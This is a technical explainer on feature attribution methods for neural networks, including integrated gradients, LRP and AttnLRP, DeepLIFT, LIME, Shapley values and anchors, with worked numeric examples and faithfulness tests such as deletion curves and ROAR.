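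For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. It doesn't correspond to any text, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding represents complete unimportance. Another common choice is the embedding of "pad", a filler token that brings texts to the same length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the embedding of "pad" is untrained and could happen to lie close to a meaningful word. He prefers "mask", the token that stands for a hidden word when models such as BERT learn to fill in gaps. Because "mask" replaces all sorts of words in training, its embedding should ideally be no closer to one word than to another. Some models, including GPT-2, have no such token.

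### Paths between word embeddings

In a language model, integrated gradients follows a line between embeddings and scores every entry of every embedding. Software then adds up the scores within each token, as the open-source library Captum does in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

The ends of the line may be real tokens, but the points between them generally aren't, since a vocabulary has a finite number of embeddings. The model never saw these points in training, and nothing in training determined how it should respond to them. For photographs, by contrast, the points on the line from a black image are darker versions of the picture. Completeness still holds for text because it depends only on the two ends, but how the total is divided among the words depends on the model's behaviour between them.

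Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. The method starts from the original word and picks a nearby word from the vocabulary as an anchor. Each entry of the embedding must move towards its baseline value without turning back, so the method corrects any anchor entry that doesn't. Suppose the word has the embedding (4, 2), the baseline is (0, 0) and the anchor is (3, 5). The first entry, 3, lies between 4 and 0 and can stay. The second, 5, lies outside the range from 2 to 0, so the method replaces it with a value one small step below 2, such as 1.8 for a path with ten steps. The next point on the path is therefore (3, 1.8), which is close to a word's embedding but doesn't match one exactly. The method then looks for the next anchor near the previous anchor.

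Sanyal and Ren tested this on three models and three sets of film reviews. In one test, they replaced the 20% of words with the highest scores with padding and measured how far the log-probability of the predicted class fell. For the small model DistilBERT on single sentences, it fell by an average of 1.26 with their method and 0.95 with integrated gradients, so their method identified more influential words. The average distance from a path point to the nearest word shrank from 0.344 to 0.227. They report better results than the older methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

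It's less certain that closeness to real words caused the improvement. On the longer IMDB reviews, choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary produced a fall of 0.83, close to the best version's 0.88 and well above the 0.45 from integrated gradients. Sanyal and Ren take this as support for their idea, since even a path through random words stays near the vocabulary. But across all settings, the distance to the nearest word correlated only weakly with measured quality (0.32 on average).

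The new path also makes the calculation harder to refine, because adding anchors changes the path itself, whereas adding points to a straight line makes the sum more accurate. To reduce the error, Sanyal and Ren had to insert extra points halfway between the existing ones. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) combines the two approaches by placing evenly spaced points on the straight line and then moving each one towards a nearby word.

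Enguehard's objection is about sentences rather than single words. Ordinary integrated gradients move all the words towards the baseline together, so the sentence halfway along may mean something quite different from the original, or be meaningless. His method, sequential integrated gradients, moves one word at a time and leaves the rest intact. For word i, the baseline is the original sentence with that word replaced by "mask", and the method follows a straight line from this baseline to the original.

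By the same proof as before, the scores of all the embedding entries of word i add up to F(x) − F(x with word i masked), which is the change in the target score when that word is masked. Before Enguehard rescales these totals within each sentence, you could get the same numbers, apart from numerical error, by running the model with and without each word masked, using no gradients. The method therefore gives "superb" and "delightful" zero each when a review contains both, just as deleting one word at a time does. As Enguehard acknowledges, the totals of different words need not add up to any overall difference.

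In his tests on sentiment classifiers, sequential integrated gradients did better than the other methods in most cases. For BERT on single sentences, masking the 20% of words it ranked highest lowered the log-probability by 1.19, compared with 0.98 for integrated gradients. This test may favour the method somewhat, since the method itself measures the effect of masking. It also needs one full calculation per word, which took about five days for BERT on 2,000 IMDB reviews with a single graphics card.

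The same experiments weaken the case for using a path that follows real words. With "mask" as the baseline, ordinary integrated gradients lowered the log-probability more than Sanyal and Ren's method did in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Changing the baseline reversed the ranking of the two paths, so comparing paths with only one baseline can be misleading.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

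Integrated gradients treat the network as a single function. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, uses its internal structure. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, assign the target score to the output unit as its relevance. Each unit then passes its relevance back to the units that feed into it, and the total stays the same from layer to layer:

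F(x) = Σ (relevance in the last hidden layer) = ... = Σ (relevance in the input layer)

They define LRP by this conservation rule rather than by a particular formula, which allows many versions, some of which give poor explanations. For example, a version could divide a linear classifier's score among the features in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's contribution. The shares would add up to the score, but every feature would appear to support the prediction, including those that counted against it.

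The rule they suggest instead keeps the signs. If unit i has the value x_i and a connection of weight w_ij to unit j, it contributes z_ij = x_i · w_ij to j. Its share of j's relevance is its share of j's total input. Because the shares become enormous when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator. In the form that Covert and Lee (2022) give in their lecture *Propagation-based explanations*, the relevance of unit i is

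R_i = Σ_j R_j × z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)), where z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j

Here b_j is the unit's constant term, or bias. The sign makes ε push the denominator away from zero.

For example, a layer might have inputs x1 = 1 and x2 = 2 and two units, A and B, with no bias terms. The weights on x1 and x2 are 3 and 1 for A, and 4 and −1 for B.

| | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|
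| x1 = 1 | 3 | 4 |
| x2 = 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Total | 5 | 2 |

Both totals are positive, so both units pass them on. If the target score is A + 2B, it equals 5 + 4 = 9, and the relevances are 5 for A and 4 for B. With ε = 0, the inputs receive

R_1 = 5 × 3/5 + 4 × 4/2 = 3 + 8 = 11

R_2 = 5 × 2/5 + 4 × (−2)/2 = 2 − 4 = −2

These add up to 9. The second input supports the score through A and opposes it more strongly through B. With ε = 1 in this layer, the denominators become 6 and 3, and the relevances shrink to about 7.8 and −1. The ε term absorbs the missing 2.2, more than half of it at B, where the contributions partly cancelled.

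Each run of LRP divides up one output score among the inputs. For the text classifiers in *What is relevant in a text document?*, LRP runs once per class and produces a separate map each time.

### When LRP reduces to gradient times input

Gradient times input gives the same scores. The derivative of A + 2B is 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 with respect to x1 and 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1 with respect to x2, and multiplying these by the inputs gives 11 and −2.

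This holds for any network of ReLUs if ε is negligible and the constants' share of the relevance is not redistributed. Suppose unit j has output a_j, and write its relevance as a_j · c_j. If the unit is active, a_j equals z_j, so dividing by z_j leaves c_j, and unit i receives x_i · w_ij · c_j. If the unit is inactive, its output and relevance are zero, and it passes nothing back. The relevance of unit i is therefore x_i times the sum of w_ij · c_j over the active units, and backpropagation uses the same sum to compute the derivative with respect to x_i.

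In this form, LRP still has the saturation problem. In the two-cue example, f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), the ReLU outputs 0 when both words are present, so the entire relevance of 1 goes to the constant 1 at the start of the formula and none reaches the words. Sundararajan and colleagues group LRP with DeepLIFT as methods that step over flat regions, but the epsilon rule doesn't do so here.

### DeepLIFT

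DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje presented in their 2017 paper on propagating activation differences, compares every unit in the network with its own value at the baseline. For a ReLU, it replaces the slope with the ratio

multiplier = (change in output) / (change in input)

where both changes are relative to the baseline. The method then multiplies and adds these ratios backwards through the network, as backpropagation does with derivatives.

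For the two-cue review, the ReLU's input falls from 1 at the baseline (0, 0) to −1 when both words are present, a change of −2. Its output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The multiplier is therefore 0.5, although the ReLU's slope at the input is 0. Each word enters the ReLU with a minus sign, and the formula subtracts the ReLU's output, so the signs cancel and each word gets 0.5, as with integrated gradients.

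DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree here because, for a single ReLU, the average slope along a straight line is the total change in output divided by the total change in input, which is DeepLIFT's multiplier. Enguehard, citing Ancona and colleagues (2017), describes DeepLIFT as an approximation of integrated gradients. DeepLIFT needs only one run on the baseline, one on the input and one backward pass.

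DeepLIFT also reduces to gradient times input when a ReLU network has no constants and the baseline is zero. Every unit is then zero at the baseline, so the multiplier of a ReLU, like its slope, is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Integrated gradients give the same scores because shrinking the input shrinks every unit in proportion and never switches one on or off. Constants make the methods' scores differ, and in the two-cue formula they create the plateau.

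With several ReLUs, DeepLIFT can give different maps for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed an example, using the functions

P(x1, x2) = max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))

Q(x1, x2) = max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only if x1 is below 1, and then both functions return 0. P and Q are therefore equal for every input. For the input (3, 1), both return 1. With the baseline (0, 0), the formulas give these scores for x1 and x2:

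| Method | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, constants get no share | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, constants keep their share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

In P, the constant −1 enters the outer ReLU together with both features. The ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 0.5, which halves the credit of both features. In Q, the constant is inside the ReLU applied to x1, so it lowers only the credit of x1, from 3 to 2. The attributions differ because DeepLIFT divides up a constant's effect where the constant occurs, and that place differs between the two networks.

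Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a serious fault, since two rounds of training could produce different weights that implement the same function, and the explanations would differ for no good reason. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats their finding that DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance. The table shows that whether LRP does so depends on the version. If the constants keep their share, the scores are those of gradient times input, which is invariant but can miss saturated features.

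### LRP for attention layers

The epsilon rule is designed for weighted sums, but modern language models are transformers, whose attention layers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input. An attention layer computes comparison scores between tokens, turns them into weights with softmax, and returns, for each token, a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which carry their content.

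*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives separate rules for these operations. For example, if two tokens have values 4 and 8 and attention weights 0.75 and 0.25, the output is 3 + 2 = 5. Gradient times input would assign 3 to both the first weight and the first value, and 2 to both the second weight and the second value. These add up to 10 because the method counts each product twice. AttnLRP instead splits each product equally between its two factors. If the output has a relevance of 5, the weights get 1.5 and 1, and so do the values.

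The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax to the comparison scores. If score i is u_i and its weight is s_i, the rule is

R(u_i) = u_i × (R(s_i) − s_i × Σ_j R(s_j))

Comparison scores of 1.10 and 0 produce the weights 0.75 and 0.25. The first score gets a relevance of 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5), or about −0.41. This is negative because raising the score would move attention from the value 8 to the value 4 and lower the output. The second score gets 0 because the score itself is 0. The attention weights had a total relevance of 2.5 and the comparison scores get a total of −0.41, so a constant term absorbs about 2.91, which is more than the weights' total. Achtibat and colleagues defend the constant term by arguing that a softmax returns equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so the inputs can't account for the whole output. The rule is still partly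 arbitrary, because adding 1 to both comparison scores would leave the attention weights unchanged but change the relevances to about −0.79 and 0.38.

Transformers also contain normalization layers, which divide a vector by a measure of its own size. Doubling the vector barely changes the result, so gradient times input would lose almost all the relevance there. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a fixed number and passes the relevance through unchanged, a solution from Ali and colleagues (2022).

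Ali and colleagues' method, CP-LRP, also treats the attention weights as fixed. It sends relevance back only through the values, so a token can receive relevance for the content it supplied but not for its effect on the attention weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations also left out the blocks between the attention layers.

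To compare the methods, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens with a baseline value, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two curves of the model's confidence. A larger gap indicates that the scores distinguish better between tokens that matter to the model and tokens that don't. The results for LLaMA 2-7b, a language model from 2023, were:

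| Method | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On Wikipedia, the next-best method, which combines attention weights with gradients, scored 9.79. AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP was largest in Mixtral 8x7b, a mixture-of-experts model. When this model answered questions about a passage, AttnLRP gave its highest score to a token in the correct answer 96% of the time, while CP-LRP did so 50% of the time. Scoring the methods this way measures plausibility, since it assumes that the model relied only on the words people had marked as the answer.

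LRP also assigns a relevance to every intermediate unit, which can suggest where to intervene. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the small model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a unit in layer 17 that responded to texts about cold. The researchers switched this unit off and strongly amplified another that they had linked to sweets. The model then placed ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the second unit promotes words about sweets, but because they changed both units together, it is weaker evidence of how much the first contributed to "Arctic".

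The equal split in AttnLRP can break implementation invariance. For example, if a network computes a × (b × c), the rule gives half the relevance to a and a quarter each to b and c. If it computes the same product as (a × b) × c, the rule gives half to c and a quarter each to a and b.

Several papers since 2024 revise or extend LRP for transformers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proposes including information about each token's position in the text. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) deals with cases where LRP disagrees with the effect of removing one token at a time. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses the problem that each new architecture tends to need its own implementation. Its method, DynamicLRP, moves backwards through the graph of elementary operations that software already records for computing gradients. An operation normally passes on its relevance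 only after it has received all the relevance due from later operations.

LRP can also run as ordinary backpropagation with altered derivatives. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form for a forecasting model, multiplying each input by a gradient computed with modified rules for the attention and normalization layers. This needs only one backward pass, so it takes about as much compute as gradient times input.

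## Approximating the decision boundary around one input

Gradient methods and relevance propagation need access to the inside of a network. Other attribution methods only run the model on altered versions of the input and record how the target score changes. They therefore also work for models without useful gradients, such as decision trees, and for models available only as an online service.

### Occlusion

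Occlusion removes one part of the input at a time. The score of feature i is the resulting fall in the target score:

a_i = F(x) − F(x without i)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position, to see whether the network had located the object or relied on its surroundings. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the idea to words and phrases. It also used cases where erasing a word improved the decision, because these reveal words the network was wrong to rely on.

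Occlusion measures whether a word is necessary while all the others remain, so it gives redundant words such as "superb" and "delightful" a score of 0 each. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) found the same problem with real classifiers. A procedure that removed features one at a time missed many of the features that decision trees used, because changing a single feature often had no effect.

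Removing words in groups would reveal the redundancy, but a review of 20 words has 2²⁰ subsets, more than a million. So practical methods run the model on a sample of these subsets and summarize the results in one score per word.

### LIME step by step

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, summarizes them with a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single input. For a text, it works as follows:

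1. Describe the text by a presence vector z with one entry per distinct word, 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not. The original text is all ones.
2. Draw random masks, which set some entries to 0, and delete those words from the text.
3. Run the model on each shortened text and record the target score f(z), usually the probability of a class.
4. Give each shortened text a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width. Texts close to the original count most.
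5. Fit a linear function g(z) = w0 + w1z1 + ... + wnzn that minimizes Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², using at most K words.

The weights w1 to wn form the attribution map. LIME chooses the K words with the lasso, a regression that shrinks weak weights to exactly zero. LIME then fits the remaining weights by least squares. For a photograph, each entry of z stands for a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and a 0 turns the patch grey.

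Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words for any review, so the researchers knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of them. They also used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", a word from the message headers. It occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

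In another experiment, they deliberately trained a classifier to identify wolves by snow, and showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Ten students trusted it at first, but only three did after seeing LIME's maps. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The same students judged the same pictures both times, so part of the change may have come from seeing them again.

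### How the fitted line relates to the boundary

Suppose the two-cue classifier calls a review positive when f is above 0.5. Since f = x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1, the decision boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 0.5. A linear fit that uses each of the four possible masks once, with equal weights, gives

g = 0.25 + 0.5x1 + 0.5x2

This function equals 0.5 exactly where x1 + x2 = 0.5, so its boundary is the same as the classifier's. Its weights, (0.5, 0.5), are perpendicular to the boundary, as the gradient of a linear classifier is. But g differs from f by 0.25 on all four reviews. For example, it returns 0.25 for the empty review and 1.25 for the one with both words.

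No straight line matches a curved boundary perfectly, so the fitted line can approximate at most the stretch near the input. LIME also fits the scores rather than searching for the boundary, so if no mask changes the predicted class, the line g = 0.5 may lie far from any text given to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting the error of the fit, since a model can be too nonlinear for a straight line even close to the input. The presence vector is another limit, because some features can't be expressed as a choice of patches. A classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, responds to the colour of the whole picture.

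Mardaoui and Garreau proved in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) that, for a linear model, LIME's score for a word is approximately the model's weight for that word times the word's value in the document. This product is the same as gradient times input.

### Kernel width and sampling

In LIME's text software, the weight of a mask depends only on the fraction t of distinct words that it removes:

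π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²))

Here ν is the kernel width, with a default of 0.25. If a review consists only of "superb" and "delightful", and each of the four masks enters the fit once, the width has a large effect:

| Width ν | Weight of the empty review | Score of each word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| very large | 1 | 0.50 |

A narrow kernel gives almost no weight to the empty review, the only one with a different score, so the result is nearly the same as occlusion's. A wide kernel weights all four reviews equally.

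Changing the kernel width can even reverse the sign of a score. Mardaoui and Garreau found a review in which "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in its favour above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width. On numerical tabular data, a narrow kernel can reduce every score to zero, as Gaudel et al. (2022) found in *s-LIME* when they explained a wine classifier with a width of 0.1 instead of the default 0.75. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) therefore recommends large widths. These make the scores more stable, but the surrogate then describes a larger region around the input.

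LIME's scores also depend on how it draws its masks. The text software first picks how many words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks which ones. In the two-word review, half the masks keep one word and half keep none. With a very wide kernel, the fit gives each word a score of about 1 instead of 0.5.

Because the masks are random, two runs can also produce different maps. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows. The number of samples their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and contains the factor exp(10/ν²), which is e¹⁶⁰ at the default width. This is a worst-case bound, so far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the proof does not show that the default of 5,000 is enough.

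### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the target score when the model has only the features in the set S. Put the n features in a random order, add them one by one, and credit each with the change it causes. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

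The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In the two-cue review, whichever word comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. First, the scores satisfy completeness, with the case where no features are known as the baseline. Second, a missing feature gets a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its score does not fall. LIME chooses its weights by rule of thumb, so its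 scores can violate the first and third properties.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, computes Shapley values with the same kind of linear fit as LIME. It drops the limit on the number of words and gives a mask that keeps k of n features the weight

π(k) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. For four features, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for masks that keep one, two and three. Small and large subsets therefore count most, whereas LIME's weights only fall with distance from the original.

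When k = 0 or k = n, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is treated as infinite. The fit must therefore match the scores of the empty and full inputs exactly, which guarantees completeness.

Using all masks still requires 2ⁿ runs of the model, so Kernel SHAP uses a sample of them. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early description of the method, reports experiments in which the regression estimated Shapley values for decision trees much more accurately than averaging over a sample of orders.

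### Three redundant cues

For two cues, Shapley values match the linear fit that uses every mask once with equal weights. Now suppose the review also contains "moving" and any one of the three words is enough for the full score of 1.

Each word comes first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. Kernel SHAP gives the same values. Its fit must return 0 for the empty review and 1 for the full one, so the three weights add up to 1. The weights are equal because the words play identical roles.

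In the equal-weight fit, a word's score is the classifier's average score on the masks that keep the word minus its average on those that remove it. The four masks that keep "superb" all score 1. Of the four that remove it, three score 1 and one scores 0, for an average of 0.75. "Superb" therefore gets 0.25. The three words' scores add up to 0.75, although the classifier's score rises by 1 from the empty review to the full one. The fitted function returns 0.5 for the empty review and 1.25 for the full one.

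| Score of each word | Two cues | Three cues | Ten cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal-weight linear fit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 |

The difference comes from how the methods average. "Superb" changes the score only when both other words are absent, which is one of the four subsets of those words. The equal-weight fit weights all four subsets equally, so this one counts for a quarter. Shapley values weight each subset size (none, one or two other words) equally, and the empty subset is the only one of its size, so it counts for a third. With two cues, there is one subset of each size, so the two averages are the same.

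The scores from the equal-weight fit are called Banzhaf values, and *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves the equivalence for any function of subsets. They measure how often a word makes a difference. But they don't generally add up to the score, and with ten redundant cues they would account for only 2% of it. Shapley values always account for all of it, though an impossibility theorem limits what complete and linear methods can reveal about a model's behaviour.

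### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that holds the predicted class fixed. For a text, it is a short list of words whose presence almost guarantees the prediction, whatever happens to the rest. The researchers behind LIME developed the method, and *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes an early version. Its precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that keep the original class:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A)

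Here f returns the class rather than a score. A rule's coverage is the share of inputs to which it applies. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the output the method seeks as the rule with the largest coverage among those that very probably reach a chosen precision. The method estimates precision from random samples. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) gives an example in which a rule of four words for a positive restaurant review had a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

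In the two-cue review, "superb" and "delightful" are each an anchor with a precision of 1. Anchors succeed where occlusion finds nothing because they test whether words are sufficient. But the method returns only one rule, so a reader who sees "superb" never learns that "delightful" would also have been enough. An anchor also gives no score per feature, so it isn't an attribution map, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023) notes that anchors can become complicated or apply to very few inputs near the decision boundary, where small changes flip the class.

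### What replaces a removed feature

Most models can't run with part of the input missing, so something has to take its place. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods that rely on removal. Some insert zeros, a default value or a blur, some draw replacements from data or a generative model, and some train a separate model for each set of features. The paper treats this choice as independent of how a method summarizes the results, so two maps can both contain Shapley values and still differ.

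Replacements can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with random black patches or a review with half its words deleted. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to label any picture with many black pixels "dog". The Shapley values for a photograph of a dog would then partly reflect how the classifier handles black pixels. The paper also cites Slack and colleagues (2020), who manipulated a model's explanations by changing its behaviour only on such unnatural inputs.

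### Independent or conditional values

Instead of one fixed replacement, a method can average the target score over many plausible values of the missing features. There are two common ways to draw these values:

- The interventional (or marginal) version draws them from the data without regard to the features that remain.
- The observational (or conditional) version draws them only from cases that match the remaining features.

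Lundberg and Lee defined their values conditionally but approximated them by assuming independent features, which in practice gives the interventional version.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. To adapt their main example to reviews, suppose a classifier checks only for "superb", and half of all reviews contain both "superb" and "delightful" while the other half contain neither. The average score is 0.5, and a review with both words scores 1. With interventional values, "superb" gets the whole difference of 0.5 and "delightful" gets 0. With conditional values, each word gets 0.25, because the presence of "delightful" implies that "superb" is present too. Janzing and colleagues consider it a mistake to give "delightful" any credit, since the classifier never checks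 for it. They regard the model's inputs as the causes of its output, and changing one input by hand doesn't change the others.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten features. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to those seven as well. In a fairness review, this could suggest that a model uses a feature it was built to exclude. Conditional values also depend on how the analyst estimates them. If every number in a patient's record is unique in the data, fixing any one leaves only that patient, and all ten features get identical scores.

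The objection to interventional values is that they rely on the model's output for combinations of features that never occur. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, warns that interventional values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other, because these outputs have little practical relevance. Covert and colleagues also favour conditional values, arguing that they are the only choice consistent with the axioms of probability.

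Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, on loan applicants who want to lower their predicted risk of default, the researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and moved up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with interventional values. This was almost certain in advance, because in their linear model a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the log-odds of default fall when the feature moves to the average. The result still confirms that interventional values describe what the model will do.

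Chen and colleagues' other experiment is aimed at scientists who want to learn about nature rather than about a particular model. Using measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did. Interventional values did about as well when the model itself spread weight over correlated genes, and that model took seconds to fit, while the conditional values took six hours to compute.

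For an attribution map meant to be faithful to the model, this reasoning favours interventional values, although the scores then depend partly on how the model responds to unnatural inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the interventional approach but evaluates the model only on realistic inputs. Researchers have not settled on one version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as standard, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. Conditional and interventional values agree when features are independent, but they can differ for text because the words in a sentence depend on each other.

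## Tests of whether the scores are faithful in classifiers

Researchers have no correct attribution map to compare against, so they test for properties a faithful map should have. For example, if a map shows the features the network relied on, removing them should change the prediction. The results depend heavily on the test. Plain gradients, for instance, pass one of the best-known tests and fail another.

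### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes the features with the highest scores first and records how fast the target score falls. Let F_0 be the target score for the full input of n features, and F_k the score after the test has removed the top k. The usual summary is the area under the curve of F_k against the fraction removed:

deletion area = (1/n) × (F_0/2 + F_1 + ... + F_(n−1) + F_n/2)

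A small area under the deletion curve means the score fell early, so the map ranked influential features first. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so a large area is better. Some papers instead report the area over the deletion curve, which is the average fall from F_0.

Take the review "a superb, delightful film" and the two-cue classifier, which gives a score of 1 if either "superb" or "delightful" is present. Three maps that rank the words differently get these results:

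| Ranking, highest first | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, delightful, a, film | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| superb, a, film, delightful | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| a, film, superb, delightful | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 |

The map in the middle row misses "delightful". It gets the best possible result on the insertion test, because "superb" is enough on its own, but does no better on the deletion test than a map that starts with the filler words. When evidence is redundant, the two areas can lead to opposite conclusions, which is a good reason to report both.

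Both areas use only the order of the features in a map, so a map with the right order but the wrong amounts gets the same areas as a correct one. They also depend on what replaces a removed feature, since the classifier's score may fall only because the altered input is unlike the training data.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network they trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

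Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains new networks after each removal. In every training and test image, it replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest, from 10% to 90% of the image's pixels. It then trains five networks from scratch on the altered images and averages their accuracy. The more the accuracy falls, the better the method has identified informative pixels. As controls, Hooker and colleagues used a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network.

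On all three image datasets, removing the pixels chosen by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. None of these methods beat the edge filter either. SmoothGrad did no better, although it takes 15 times as much computation in this set-up. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean. Squaring a single map brought the basic methods slightly above random. One reason may be that squaring removes the sign, so pixels with large negative scores move from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

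*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did poorly on ROAR, this time on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. It concludes that a method can satisfy axioms such as completeness and still miss the features that contribute most.

Later work cast doubt on the ROAR benchmark. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM, which produces blurry maps, scored slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method. Smoothing the new method's maps removed the difference.

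Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed how strongly the shape of the removed area matters. They removed pixels from photographs of birds without using any attribution map, and retrained:

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered random pixels | 75.56% | 70.99% | 61.95% |
| Accuracy, one random rectangle | 65.86% | 28.15% | 5.33% |

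Removing a rectangle of pixels can delete a bird's whole head, while removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that show much the same thing. Random rectangles would therefore score as an excellent explanation under ROAR, although they contain no information about any network.

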